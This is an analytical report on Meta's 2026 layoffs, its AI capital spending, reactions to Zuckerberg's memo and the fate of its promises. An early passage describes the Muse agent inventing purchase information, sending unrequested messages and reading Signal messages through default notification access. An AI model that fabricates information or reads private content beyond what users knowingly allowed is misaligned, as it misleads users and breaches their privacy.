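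Muse's success does not show whether Project OT's assumption was right. Millions of people can find a consumer agent useful for appointment reminders or order tracking even if engineers at Meta still have to check every change an agent makes to the code. To test the assumption, Meta would need newer figures like Bosworth's that compare features and incidents with the size of each team.

Muse has also had failures, which Meta employees described in internal posts that Reuters reviewed for *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026). One employee's usual message about weather and tides for fishing ended with two bank balances. He had never discussed banking with Muse and feared that the balances belonged to somebody else. Others received messages about childcare they had not requested and orders they had not placed.

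These posts do not establish that Muse leaked anyone's data. The agent also made up information about purchases, so it could have made up the balances, which would be less serious than sending real balances to the wrong person. The posts do not show how common such errors are among more than 10 million users.

Another case has a clearer explanation. Muse reminded an employee to answer her sister's message on Signal, a messaging service whose encryption is meant to let only the sender and recipient read a message. A colleague found that Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones. Signal's encryption protects messages as they travel between phones, but any app with access to notifications can read a message once it appears in one. Meta had given Muse this access without making sure that users knew.

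## What the AI spending cost and what the layoffs saved

A common explanation for the May layoffs is that Meta cut jobs to pay for AI. SiliconANGLE wrote that the cash from the cuts was "heading straight into AI", and Bloomberg Law's *Meta Tells Staff It Will Cut 10% of Jobs* (2026) described them as an effort to boost efficiency and offset AI spending. Nobody can trace the cash from a layoff to a data center, but Meta's accounts allow a comparison of the sums. On a plausible assumption about pay, the layoffs save about $3 billion a year, while Meta expects capital spending of at least $135 billion in 2026.

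### The growth in capital spending

Meta's capital spending rose from $39 billion in 2024 to $72.2 billion in 2025. In January 2026 the company forecast another large increase, then raised all or part of the forecast three times.

| Date | Forecast for 2026 | Meta's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 28 January | $115–135 billion | More investment in Meta Superintelligence Labs and the core business |
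| 29 April | $125–145 billion | Higher component prices and, to a lesser extent, data centers for later years |
| 29 July | $130–145 billion | Narrower range |
| 21 October | $135–145 billion | Narrower range |

The April increase came six days after Janelle Gale announced the layoffs. It added $10 billion to both ends of the range, about as much as the layoffs would save in three years. Meta attributed the increase mainly to component prices, so most of that money would buy no extra computing power.

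Meta had spent $85.8 billion by the end of September, so it would have to spend between $49 billion and $59 billion in the fourth quarter to meet its forecast. It spent $34.9 billion in the third quarter, when investors had expected $41 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026). Meta probably delayed the spending, since it raised the bottom of its forecast the day it reported these results.

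Meta said in October that its high investment would continue after 2026 but gave no target for 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). In July, analysts expected capital spending of $210 billion to $215 billion in 2027 and perhaps $265 billion in 2028, as the Chinese financial site 中财网 reported in *Meta资本支出或大幅上调 2027年规模将超2000亿* (2026).

### Profit and cash flow in 2026

Meta was financially strong when it announced the layoffs. Its operating income, or profit before interest and tax, rose 30% in the first quarter. Net income rose 61% to $26.8 billion, but $8.0 billion of that was a one-time tax benefit. Without it, net income would have risen about 13%.

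The next two quarters looked much worse. The table gives results in billions of dollars, with changes from a year earlier in brackets.

| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 56.3 (+33%) | 60.8 (+28%) | 64.6 (+26%) |
| Costs and expenses | 33.4 (+35%) | 42.0 (+55%) | 51.6 (+68%) |
| Operating income | 22.9 (+30%) | 18.8 (−8%) | 13.0 (−37%) |
| Operating income without severance and large legal charges | 22.9 | 22.4 | 22.9 |
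| Capital spending | 19.8 | 31.1 | 34.9 |
| Free cash flow | 12.4 | 0.8 | −2.1 |

Much of the fall in profit was unrelated to AI. In the second quarter, Meta recorded $2.4 billion in legal charges and $1.18 billion in severance for the May layoffs. Without these costs, operating income would have risen by about 9%. Xinhua reports that the third quarter included a $9.9 billion charge to settle with state attorneys general over teenagers' mental health.

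Even without the special charges, operating income was the same in the third quarter as in the first, because costs rose as much as revenue, which grew by $8.3 billion. Research and development accounted for $8.7 billion of the $15 billion year-over-year increase in second-quarter costs.

Meta's free cash flow, which is the cash from its operations minus its capital spending, fell 91% in the second quarter compared with a year earlier, from $8.5 billion to $784 million. It fell because capital spending grew by $14.1 billion, while cash from operations grew by $6.3 billion. Free cash flow turned negative in the third quarter for the same reason.

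In July Meta still expected its 2026 operating income to exceed the $83.3 billion it made in 2025. After the settlement, it needed about $28.6 billion in the fourth quarter to do so. That would require an operating margin of 38% to 39% on its forecast revenue of $73 billion to $76 billion. Its third-quarter margin was 20%, or 35% without the settlement.

### What the layoffs saved

The $1.18 billion severance charge works out at about $147,500 for each of the roughly 8,000 people laid off. Meta does not appear to have published an estimate of the annual savings, so any calculation needs an assumption about what an employee costs. Suppose the average is $400,000 a year, including salary, bonus, shares and benefits. The sum is then:

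8,000 people × $400,000 = $3.2 billion a year

That is between 2.2% and 2.4% of Meta's latest forecast for capital spending in 2026.

The assumed $400,000 per person may be too low for the average Meta employee. Share-based pay cost Meta $20.4 billion in 2025, according to its accounts, or about $259,000 for each of its 78,865 employees at the end of the year. The assumption would leave only $141,000 for salary, bonus and benefits. But a few AI researchers with very large pay packages raise the average, and the people laid off may well have cost less. Even at $600,000 each, the savings would be $4.8 billion, less than 4% of capital spending.

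At any realistic cost per employee, the layoffs would save far less than the increase in Meta's capital spending, which will rise by at least $63 billion between 2025 and 2026. To cover that increase, each of the 8,000 people laid off would have had to cost the company almost $8 million a year. If each employee costs $400,000 a year, dismissing all 78,000 would have saved $31 billion, about half the increase.

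The layoffs also did little for Meta's finances in 2026, and their full benefit begins in 2027. Most of the people Meta dismissed in the United States stayed on the payroll until at least 22 July, so Meta paid their wages throughout the second quarter and recorded their severance as well. If everyone laid off had left the payroll on that date, Meta would have saved about $1.4 billion by the end of December, only slightly more than the severance charge.

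Meta also closed about 6,000 vacancies. At the same assumed cost per employee, filling them would have added $2.4 billion a year. Together with the layoffs, that makes $5.6 billion a year, or about 4% of capital spending, though the $2.4 billion is spending Meta avoided rather than an existing expense it cut.

The savings from the layoffs look larger on Meta's income statement than beside its capital spending, because the income statement spreads the cost of a data center over several years as depreciation. Depreciation and similar charges for assets such as patents came to $12.4 billion in the first half of 2026, $4.1 billion more than a year earlier. Half a year's savings from the layoffs would be $1.6 billion, enough to cover almost 40% of that increase. This is the strongest argument that the layoffs offset the cost of AI, but it will weaken as Meta starts depreciating the data centers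 it is building now.

### How Meta paid for the data centers

Advertising paid for most of the AI spending. Meta's operations brought in $64.1 billion in the first half of 2026, against capital spending of $50.9 billion, so the company could have covered that spending without layoffs or borrowing.

Meta borrowed anyway, raising $24.9 billion in the second quarter after $29.9 billion at the end of 2025. Its long-term debt almost tripled in eighteen months, from $28.8 billion to $83.7 billion. Some of the new money went into reserves, and Meta held $90.3 billion in cash and securities at the end of June. It has good reason to build up cash, because it expects to spend about $50 billion in a single quarter.

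Meta had also stopped returning cash to shareholders through share buybacks, on which it spent $22.9 billion in the first half of 2025 and nothing in the first half of 2026. This freed about 14 times as much money as the layoffs would save in six months. Shareholders therefore gave up far more cash for the AI program than Meta cut from its payroll, though the employees who lost their jobs suffered more individually.

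In October Meta announced two more sources of funding. First, it would move investment from Reality Labs to AI (Gerut, 2026, *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). Cutting the division's losses by a sixth from their 2025 level would save as much as the layoffs. The second source is a planned class of non-voting shares. Existing shareholders will receive one new share for each share they own, and Meta will be able to raise money by issuing more, according to The Straits Times.

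### The reasons Meta's leaders gave

Gale's three reasons for the restructuring (offsetting other investments, efficiency and smaller teams) fit the figures to different degrees.

Her claim about offsetting investment was true, but on its own it gave employees a misleading idea of the scale. Six days after she announced the layoffs, Meta left its forecast for total 2026 expenses unchanged at $162 billion to $169 billion. Evidently, either the savings expected that year were too small to move a range $7 billion wide, or other costs had already used them up. One personnel executive had projected laying off a quarter of the company, but even that would not have paid for the data centers. If each employee costs $400,000 a year, dismissing 20,000 people would save $8 billion a year, less than 6% of capital spending.

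The savings from the layoffs are closer in size to the growth in employees' pay. Share-based compensation was $4.7 billion higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, even though Meta had about the same number of employees. Six months of savings would cover about a third of that increase. Technical talent was the main reason for the growth, so it would be more accurate to describe the layoffs as a way to help pay for more expensive employees than as a way to pay for data centers.

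Efficiency is harder to judge from the accounts. A very profitable company can still employ more people than it needs, so Meta's profits do not disprove Gale's explanation. The savings equal almost 4% of Meta's 2025 operating income, which is a worthwhile gain if the remaining employees can do the same work. Earlier cuts helped keep Meta's total costs nearly flat in 2023, but these layoffs could not do the same. In July 2026 Meta expected its costs to rise by at least $47 billion that year, about 15 times what the layoffs would save annually.

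Smaller teams would be a reason for the restructuring even if it saved nothing. Meta kept paying the 7,000 people it transferred, which cost about $2.8 billion a year on the same assumption. It would have had less reason to keep so many of them if it had mainly wanted to cut its wage bill. The transfers make more sense if its leaders wanted smaller product teams and more people making training data. The accounts therefore fit a plan to reorganise the company better than a plan to finance its data centers. They don't show what Zuckerberg was thinking, and he may have valued even a modest saving when his spending was making investors uneasy.

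### What investors wanted to know

Investors mostly asked what Meta would earn from its AI spending. Before the July results, Deutsche Bank analysts called capital spending the central dispute over Meta's shares, according to 中财网. The site reported little sign yet that generative AI was bringing in extra money on Facebook and Instagram. It also linked the shares' poor performance over the previous year to Meta's repeated spending increases.

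Meta's shares fell 4.2% in after-hours trading when it published those results (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta earnings reveal cash flow drops 91%*). Earnings were $6.18 a share, below the $7.19 analysts expected, so the AI spending was only one possible cause of the fall. In *Meta earnings series 2/2*, the technology reporter Levi Li (2026) described a widening gap between the fast-growing advertising business and the cost of AI infrastructure.

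Zuckerberg has acknowledged that Meta's share price would be higher without the AI spending, so he was probably not trying mainly to please shareholders in the short term. Cutting the data center budget by 3% would have freed more cash than laying off 8,000 people. He may have hoped that the layoffs would make the spending easier for investors to accept, but he did not need their approval because he controlled a majority of the votes.

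The AI spending could plausibly pay for itself, because a small improvement in the advertising system can be worth more to Meta than thousands of salaries. Advertising revenue was $13 billion higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. If better AI produced even a tenth of that growth, it brought in $1.3 billion that quarter, while the layoffs would save about $0.8 billion a quarter.

EconoTimes reports that Meta credited AI with helping its advertising but did not say how much of the growth AI caused. The company said that advertisers who followed recommendations from its AI business assistant increased their spending by 9% compared with similar businesses that did not. Advertisers who already planned to spend more may have been more likely to try the assistant, so the assistant may not have caused the whole difference.

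Renting computing power to other companies could also earn Meta money directly, and so could Muse. In October Zuckerberg estimated that about a quarter of Muse account holders used it on a typical day. They used it mostly for shopping, and their average purchase was above $200. Meta named commerce fees and subscriptions as possible sources of revenue but reported no revenue from Muse.

Melissa Otto, head of research at Visible Alpha, an S&P Global unit that collects analysts' forecasts, wrote before the October results that investors still wanted a clearer explanation of how the spending would lead to returns, according to Gerut. Meta's shares rose after the results, by as much as 7% in some accounts, then fell 5.4% in the next day's trading. Hours before the results, a New Mexico judge had also ordered Meta to pay $25 billion over a privacy case, so neither movement clearly shows what investors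 thought of the AI spending.

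## How the admission was received

### One report and many headlines

Most of the early coverage of the memo retold the Reuters report with stronger adjectives. IBTimes UK's *After Axing 8,000 Jobs, Mark Zuckerberg Admits Meta 'Made Mistakes'* called it a "rare and candid admission". Dunham's (2026) article for personnel managers, *‘We’ve made mistakes’*, called it "a rare public admission". The statement named no wrong decision, so "candid" overstates it, and Zuckerberg did not make it in public.

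"Rare" is a fair description of Zuckerberg's admission. He took the blame for overhiring in November 2022 (Fortune, 2022), but he was much colder in early 2025, when he cut about 3,600 people and called them "low performers". Many of them later wrote on social media that nobody had warned them about their performance (Fortune, 2026).

Some outlets also introduced errors. Miami Herald's *Mark Zuckerberg admits mistakes in leaked memo after Meta layoffs* dates Zuckerberg's remark that "success isn't a given" to April, though he wrote it on 20 May. Dunham writes that he told employees the disruption was "not entirely avoidable", which goes beyond anything Reuters quoted. She also cites a warning about 50:1 ratios from the technology executive James Stanier, which dates from March, three months before the memo.

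Dunham herself argues that Meta moved faster than its planning, communication and management could handle. Meta certainly communicated badly, but its leaders had been planning since January. Their larger problem was that they wrongly forecast what AI agents could do.

### The share price

The memo had no clear effect on Meta's shares. A copy of Paul and Babu's report went online at 6:36 p.m. New York time on Friday 12 June, after the stock market had closed, so most investors could not react until Monday. By then they also knew of Meta's plan to limit its employees' use of AI tools, which The Information had reported a few hours before the memo became public.

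Meta's shares fell about 5%, to $568, on Wednesday 17 June. Raghunath (2026), in *Meta AI Restructuring Executive Emily Dalton Smith Resigns*, linked the fall to the departure of Emily Dalton Smith, who had led product work on bringing agents into employees' jobs. That link is uncertain, because one product executive's resignation seems a small reason for such a large fall.

### Orosz's case against the restructuring

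The most detailed criticism came on 16 June, four days after the memo, from Gergely Orosz, who wrote about the restructuring and not Zuckerberg's admission. Orosz argues that Meta had one of the best engineering organisations in the industry and wrecked it within weeks, while revenue and profit were at record levels.

Orosz argues that several policies together pushed engineers who wanted to be safe to use AI as much as possible. Everyone had a month to fear for their job, and managers had begun to count token use in Meta's competitive performance reviews. These engineers might also have AI review the resulting code, because Orosz says they could lose their jobs for writing code by hand but might not for failing to review it properly.

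He also argues that Meta had begun to treat engineering as a cost center instead of a profit center. Managers try to cut spending on a cost center, but they invest in a profit center because they believe it brings in money. On this view, the reassignments did harm even where the work was useful, because they showed engineers that Meta considered them interchangeable.

Orosz connects Meta's mistakes with a wider problem described by Mitchell Hashimoto, the founder of the software company HashiCorp. Hashimoto believes that some companies, which he does not name, have "AI psychosis". Their leaders accept more software faults because they expect AI agents to fix them quickly. This can be sensible for brief outages, since a service that fails for a few seconds ten times a day may bother hardly anyone. It doesn't work for the Instagram account takeovers in May, because fixing the software doesn't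 undo what attackers have already done with the accounts.

The claim that Meta faced no outside pressure is the weakest part of the case. Meta's accounts showed none, but a company can be in danger before its revenue falls. In August, Orosz himself guessed that Zuckerberg feared a smaller rival would do to Meta what Facebook had done to Myspace. Myspace was the leading social network in early 2008 and lost more than 40 million monthly visitors over the next three years. When Orosz made this guess, Anthropic had about a twentieth of Meta's workforce and was preparing to go public at a valuation that might exceed Meta's. Such a fear may have been reasonable, even if sudden cuts and forced transfers were a poor way to imitate a startup.

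His evidence comes mostly from anonymous engineers, many of whom were looking for other jobs. It shows serious damage in some teams, particularly in infrastructure and security, but does not establish his conclusion that the whole engineering culture is "dead". He also said a recovery was possible if Meta quickly reversed the reassignments and stopped the recording.

Other writers relied on Orosz's account. John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, responded to Orosz's article with a post that blamed Zuckerberg and Alexandr Wang and suggested that Wang was effectively running Meta's engineering. But the reassigned engineers' unit reported to Andrew Bosworth, so Wang's influence on it is partly a guess based on his background in data labelling. Downes, a Canadian writer on education technology, argued more broadly that an organisation that treats its staff as disposable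 risks "throwing away its core".

### Whether Meta wanted people to resign

Joseph Redmon, the computer scientist who created the image-recognition system YOLO, suggested the more cynical explanation that dull reassignments push people to resign, and an employer does not have to pay severance to someone who resigns. The reply to Redmon was that reviewing data by hand is valuable work, so Meta had a good reason to assign it to capable people.

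Both could be right, because work can be valuable to Meta and still drive away the person doing it. The engineers' assignments did require skill. But the value of the work weakens Redmon's suggestion, because Meta had a use for these people whether or not it wanted them to leave.

The finances don't support the suggestion either. Severance for the May layoffs averaged about $147,500 a person. If 1,000 reassigned employees had resigned, Meta would have avoided roughly $150 million in severance, about a thousandth of its planned capital spending. It would have saved more by no longer paying their salaries, but laying them off would have saved that money too.

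Meta also tried to reverse some resignations. Orosz reported in August that it was offering staff-level and principal engineers, who rank above its senior engineers, between $400,000 and more than $1 million in shares if they withdrew their resignations. One of these engineers had resigned because of a forced move to data labelling. A $1 million grant would pay the average severance of almost seven people. The offers are strong evidence that Meta did not want to lose its most experienced engineers. They are weaker evidence about its other employees, since the people Orosz interviewed knew of no such offers to lower-ranking engineers.

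### Former employees and labour advocates

Ryan Nystrom, a former Instagram engineer who builds AI products at the software company Notion, urged his friends at Meta to leave. In a message that Orosz quoted, he wrote that "the handcuffs are an illusion," referring to the shares that employees give up when they resign. Nystrom was also inviting them to join Notion, so he had an interest in their leaving.

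Labour advocates had already responded to the layoffs in May. The board of the Alphabet Workers Union (2026), which organises workers at Google's parent company, condemned "callous actions" by chief executives who praise their workers and then dismiss them by email. It compared Meta's layoffs with Google's in January 2023, when some employees arrived at work to find that their badges no longer opened the doors. The union urged technology workers to organise, according to NABET-CWA's *In Wake of Meta Layoffs, Alphabet Workers Union-CWA Calls on Tech Workers*. Zuckerberg's memo would not have answered this criticism, because he offered employees more stability but no say in later decisions.

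### What Block, Cloudflare and Amazon said

Three other technology companies that made large cuts in 2026 gave quite different explanations.

| Company | Cuts announced in 2026 | Main explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 16,000 corporate jobs, January | Too many layers of management |
| Block | More than 4,000 of over 10,000 jobs, February | AI tools let a smaller team do more |
| Cloudflare | More than 1,100 jobs, May | AI agents had changed how the company works |
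| Meta | About 8,000 jobs, May | Efficiency, and offsetting other investments |

Of the four, only Zuckerberg is known to have said that his company had made mistakes in its restructuring. Jack Dorsey, Block's chief executive, came closest when he announced the layoffs there, writing that Block had "built in flexibility" in case it got some decisions wrong, according to Shopifreaks' *Block rehires at least four employees after February layoffs* (2026).

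However, Block had rehired at least four people by mid-March, including one who was told that the layoff was a "clerical error", according to Business Today's *Jack Dorsey-led Block rehires a few laid-off employees* (2026). Four people are only about 0.1% of those Block dismissed. Investors had welcomed the cuts, and Block's shares rose more than 20% before trading opened the next day (Kurtenbach, 2026).

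Cloudflare, which helps websites run quickly and resist attacks, admitted no mistakes. Its founders, Prince and Zatlyn, called the layoffs "the right decision" and denied that they were meant to cut costs. They wrote in *Building for the future* that the company's use of AI had grown by more than 600% in three months. That figure measures how much employees used the tools, not how much more they got done, and Meta had learned that the two can differ greatly.

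The founders did handle employees' uncertainty better than Meta. They told every employee within about an hour whether they still had a job, and argued that repeated cuts prolong uncertainty. Meta's employees waited almost a month, while its leaders were planning a second round of cuts for November.

Amazon's executives mostly avoided crediting AI for job cuts, which leaves them less to retract if AI can't replace the employees they cut. Andy Jassy, the chief executive, told investors that the October 2025 cuts were "not even really AI driven, not right now at least", and attributed them to culture, Gizmodo reports. In January the personnel chief, Beth Galetti, spoke of "removing bureaucracy", according to Bloomberg's *Amazon to Cut 16,000 Corporate Positions to Trim Bureaucracy* (2026).

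In May, The Next Web (2026) contrasted Cloudflare, which said that AI was doing the work, with Meta, which needed money for AI. That contrast is weaker now, because Project OT was also based on the assumption that agents would take over employees' work. The investor Marc Andreessen, who joined Facebook's board in 2008, told a podcast that "every large company is overstaffed" and that AI had become a "silver bullet excuse" for layoffs, Fortune (2026) reports. His view may fit the cuts to Meta's management layers, but it can't explain why Meta moved 7,000 people into AI work and kept paying them.

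### A real correction of course

If Zuckerberg had concluded that the restructuring went too far, he would probably reverse the parts that did the most harm. Meta would return engineers to understaffed teams and reduce the maximum number of people a manager can oversee. It would also keep people in those teams even after AI agents improved, at least until it had evidence that fewer people could do the work.

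Several decisions fit this reading. Zuckerberg had already stopped planning for the November layoffs. The State of AI reports that by late June Meta was letting reassigned engineers choose whether to continue, and attributes the change to their revolt. Meta also cancelled some of the layoffs in Britain, where Orosz heard that several infrastructure and security teams would lose no engineers after all.

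The British reversals go further than anything Zuckerberg conceded in the published passages of the memo. But British law requires employers to consult staff before a mass layoff, and Meta made the reversals at the end of that consultation. American employees had no equivalent process. The reversals may therefore show that Meta reconsidered individual cuts because it had to, not that Zuckerberg had changed his view of the layoffs as a whole.

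### An attempt to keep staff from leaving

A company worried mainly about resignations would focus on the people it most feared losing. Zuckerberg's promises of stability, new roles and better-funded team events would all help keep staff, and the share grants are even stronger evidence that Meta was worried about resignations. Orosz reports that Meta had not previously made counteroffers to engineers who resigned.

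The grants did not always work. Meta offered more than $1 million each to three engineers who had offers from Anthropic. Two refused, and the third accepted but left a month later. Another engineer used Meta's offer to get more money from Google, then went there.

Some of this pressure would have existed without the restructuring. Meta set the size of many employees' stock grants in March 2022 and March 2023, when its shares traded at around $200. In August 2026 the shares traded at about $540, so those grants had nearly tripled in value. Employees who held them faced a large drop in pay once the grants ran out, unless Meta replaced them generously. Employees who spoke to Orosz were waiting for new grants around January.

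On this reading, Meta would make those grants large, especially for senior engineers, and would treat employees well while competitors were trying to hire them. It would have less reason to keep its promises if the job market weakened. It would also do little for people with few outside offers, even if the reassignments had hurt them just as much.

### A concession about execution only

Zuckerberg may instead have thought that Meta had the right plan but carried it out badly. This interpretation fits the memo's wording best, since he still defended the smaller teams and the new AI roles. Small suggested that the apology "may be less about the past than the future", because Meta was raising its AI spending and more disruption was likely. Zuckerberg's prediction of further mistakes makes sense if he intended to continue.

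His July remarks complicate this reading a little, because he admitted that the plan had relied on agents improving faster than they did, which is a fault in the plan and not just in its execution. But he said the bets had not paid off "yet", so he may have dropped the timetable but kept the goal.

In that case Meta would communicate better and give managers fewer people to oversee, but it would keep the small pods and continue to train agents on employees' work. It would try larger cuts again once the agents were good enough. One long-serving engineer who talked to Orosz about whether to stay expected the next round of layoffs in early 2027, just after Zuckerberg's assurance expires.

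## What became of the promises

By early December 2026, Meta had acted on at least two of the five promises in the June memo. It had let reassigned engineers stop training AI models and had begun looking for more managers in Applied AI Engineering. Zuckerberg's expectation about layoffs also seems to have been right so far, with less than four weeks of the year left.

| Promise | What would count as keeping it | What reports show | How sure we can be |
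|---|---|---|---|
| No more company-wide layoffs expected in 2026 | No cut across the whole company before 1 January 2027 | No such cut by early November; up to about 100 voluntary departures in France | Fairly sure until early November, but the year has not ended |
| Meta will try to find new roles for people moved to training AI models | People who want to leave that work get other jobs at Meta | Meta made the work voluntary in June | Fairly sure of the new policy; how many people changed jobs is not established |
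| Meta will scale back the widening of managers' duties | Managers have fewer people to oversee | In September Meta asked some Applied AI staff to become managers again | Fairly sure that Meta asked; a new limit is not established |
| Higher budgets for offsites and events | Teams have more to spend than before June | Not established | No basis for a judgement |
| A large hackathon in July | The event took place | Planned for 14–16 July; whether it took place is not established | No basis for a judgement |

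### Layoffs since June

The evidence that no second company-wide layoff took place is indirect. In September, *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta bet that AI would shrink its management ranks* (Tronco, 2026) reviewed Meta's job cuts and mentioned none after May. On 4 November, La Lettre's *Meta France lance un plan de départs* (2026) still gave the 10% cut announced in April as the background to new departures at Meta's French subsidiary. Another cut on that scale would have eliminated thousands of jobs, and a journalist writing about departures at Meta would be unlikely to omit it.

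Meta was preparing a cut limited to France, where up to about 100 of its 300 employees could leave voluntarily, according to *Meta supprime un tiers de ses effectifs en France* (Ficca, 2026). It was using a *rupture conventionnelle collective*, in which a company and its staff representatives agree on terms for voluntary departures. If too few people volunteer, French law does not let the employer dismiss others to make up the number.

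It is unclear whether these departures are new or a late part of the May layoffs. La Lettre places them after the global cut but doesn't say they were part of it. Collective departures in France require negotiation, which could explain a delay of several months. But Meta was planning to cut a much larger share of its French staff than the tenth it had cut worldwide, which would have been only 30 of 300 people.

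Either way, the plan does not contradict Zuckerberg's assurance. A hundred people are about 0.15% of the workforce that remained after May, and Meta would need nearly 70 plans of that size to match another 10% layoff. But the cut is large for employees of the French office, which would lose a third of its staff.

Smaller cuts in other teams and dismissals for poor performance are harder to trace. Project OT's planners had intended to push out people they considered weak performers, but it is not established whether Meta did so after June. Departures in July and August are poor evidence of a new round of layoffs, because many people laid off in May left the payroll in those months.

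Meta's headcount does not settle the question yet. Tronco gives a figure of 75,472 employees for the end of June, which still included those laid off in May. That count also came less than three weeks after the memo, so the counts for the end of September and December would be a better check. Even a clear drop would not prove that Meta had laid anyone off, since headcount also falls when the company doesn't replace people who resign.

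Zuckerberg has said nothing comparable about 2027. The Next Web reported that, in a 6,500-word essay published over the summer, he predicted plenty of jobs across the economy but said "company sizes may shrink". Meta was also advertising that it was betting on people. The two messages are compatible if he expects new companies to do most of the hiring, but that would do little to reassure Meta employees.

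### Reassigned employees

Within two weeks of the memo, Meta went further than Zuckerberg's promise to try to find new roles. It told employees it had moved into AI training that it would now "defer to each individual's choice" about whether to help. The State of AI's *Meta Drafted Thousands of Engineers Into AI Training* (2026) reported this on 25 June, citing an internal memo obtained by Business Insider. A Meta spokesperson said the change gave employees more flexibility. About six weeks earlier, most of those transferred had learned of the compulsory move from an unexpected email.

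Permission to stop writing exercises is much less useful to an engineer who has no other job to go to. Suppose Meta moves an engineer out of a 12-person team and then turns the team into a pod of five. When the engineer decides to stop, the old job no longer exists, and Meta has also closed about 6,000 vacancies.

Some teams needed people. People Matters' *Meta layoffs*, which draws on the Reuters investigation, reports that a few engineering divisions had shrunk by almost 30% by late May. It is unclear whether Meta let those divisions take their engineers back.

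Tronco describes the offer more narrowly, writing that "some workers" in the unit later received the option to pursue other opportunities within Meta. That could mean they had to apply for posts like any other internal candidate, or it could equally be a loose summary of the June policy.

It is also unclear how many people left Applied AI Engineering, but the unit clearly did not empty, since Meta was reorganising it in September and looking for more managers there. If half of its 6,500 members had left and all of its roughly 130 managers had stayed, each manager would have had about 25 people instead of 50, and Meta would have had less need to recruit more managers.

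Meta also had a reason to keep people in the unit. The State of AI argues that the company still needed difficult, human-written problems that its models could not solve, and that giving engineers the option to leave did not help it get those problems.

One engineer's experience suggests that it wasn't obvious to everyone how to return to their old team. Orosz reports that Meta offered shares to the engineer who resigned over a forced move to data labelling, but he doesn't mention an offer to return to the old team. He also doesn't say when the engineer resigned, so the engineer may have started looking for another job before Meta made the work voluntary.

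### Managers

In September, Meta asked individual contributors in Applied AI Engineering whether they wanted to become managers, Tronco writes, citing a Business Insider report based on four people familiar with the matter. This was the clearest sign that Meta was scaling back its flat structure. Switching was voluntary, and some of the unit's engineers had managed teams before Meta moved them into non-managerial jobs. Meta did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

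How much this helped depends on how many people agreed. Cutting the unit's ratio from 50 to 25 would take about 130 volunteers, and cutting it to ten would take about 520. Neither the number of volunteers nor any new maximum is known, so the promise could have led to anything from a small adjustment to a conventional management structure.

Meta had created some of this shortage itself. In May it had laid off enough software engineering managers in California and Washington state to provide one for about every ten people in Applied AI Engineering, although not all of those managers would have been suited to the work.

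Meta was also reversing a policy from 2023, when it told many managers and directors to become individual contributors or leave, a process it called "flattening". An engineer who gave up a team then or in 2026 might reasonably hesitate to take on another, since Meta could change the policy again.

The September request concerned only one unit, whereas Zuckerberg had acknowledged a wider concern about managers' growing responsibilities. Meta had also wanted each head of a unit organised into pods to oversee up to 50 people. People Matters reports that small AI-assisted teams were still operating in parts of the company in late August, but it is unclear whether the heads of those units had fewer people to oversee by then.

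This partial change is consistent with a Reuters article carried by Aaj News in July, which described Meta's executives as trying to moderate some of the changes "without fundamentally changing course". Adding managers to Applied AI Engineering makes the unit easier to work in but doesn't change its purpose. It may also have been meant to persuade engineers to stay once they were free to leave.

### The hackathon and team budgets

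Before the hackathon was due to start, employees complained about Zuckerberg's call to have fun, according to *Mark Zuckerberg ordonne aux employés restants de recommencer à s'amuser*, an article on the French technology site Developpez.com. They said it was out of touch because they were overloaded with the work of colleagues he had dismissed. They were also expected to carry out the company's shift to AI.

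They objected more to the time the event took than to the event itself. Several days away from the usual work are a burden for a team that has just lost members, though a team with slack might welcome the break. Workload was still an issue in August, when The Next Web reported that Andrew Bosworth had told employees to stop citing productivity gains from AI as a reason for time off.

The anger is not evidence of whether the hackathon went ahead. Holding it would keep the literal promise, but Zuckerberg also wanted the event to encourage teams to work together on Meta's latest models. Judging whether it did so would require evidence of what the teams built and whether anyone kept working on it afterwards.

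Outsiders could not tell from Meta's accounts whether the company had kept its promise of bigger event budgets. An extra $500 a year for each of 67,500 employees would cost about $34 million, less than a thousandth of Meta's costs in the third quarter alone. Only Meta or its employees could say whether teams received the money.

### Stability

Zuckerberg had also written that he wanted to provide "as much stability as possible" in future organisational changes. This was more an aim than a promise, since he set no standard for it, but Meta kept reorganising. An AI infrastructure engineer wrote to Orosz about whether to leave. The engineer's reasons to go included the continuing reorganisations and low confidence that directors and vice presidents could manage them. One reorganisation then gave the engineer a supportive manager and a reason to stay, but the engineer resigned a month later,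 after a startup improved its offer.

Meta could not keep its other promises without some of this upheaval. If it appointed 130 more managers in Applied AI Engineering and gave each 25 people, about half the unit would have a new manager. Returning engineers to product teams would also disrupt the teams they left and the teams they joined. Undoing the May restructuring, as some employees wanted, would require another reorganisation.

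Meta had to regain its employees' confidence. The share of favourable responses in its half-yearly Pulse survey fell from 74% to 55%, The Next Web reports. It is unclear whether employees answered before or after the June memo, so the fall can't be used to judge how they received it. The next survey would be a better test, since by then they would have had months to see what Meta did.
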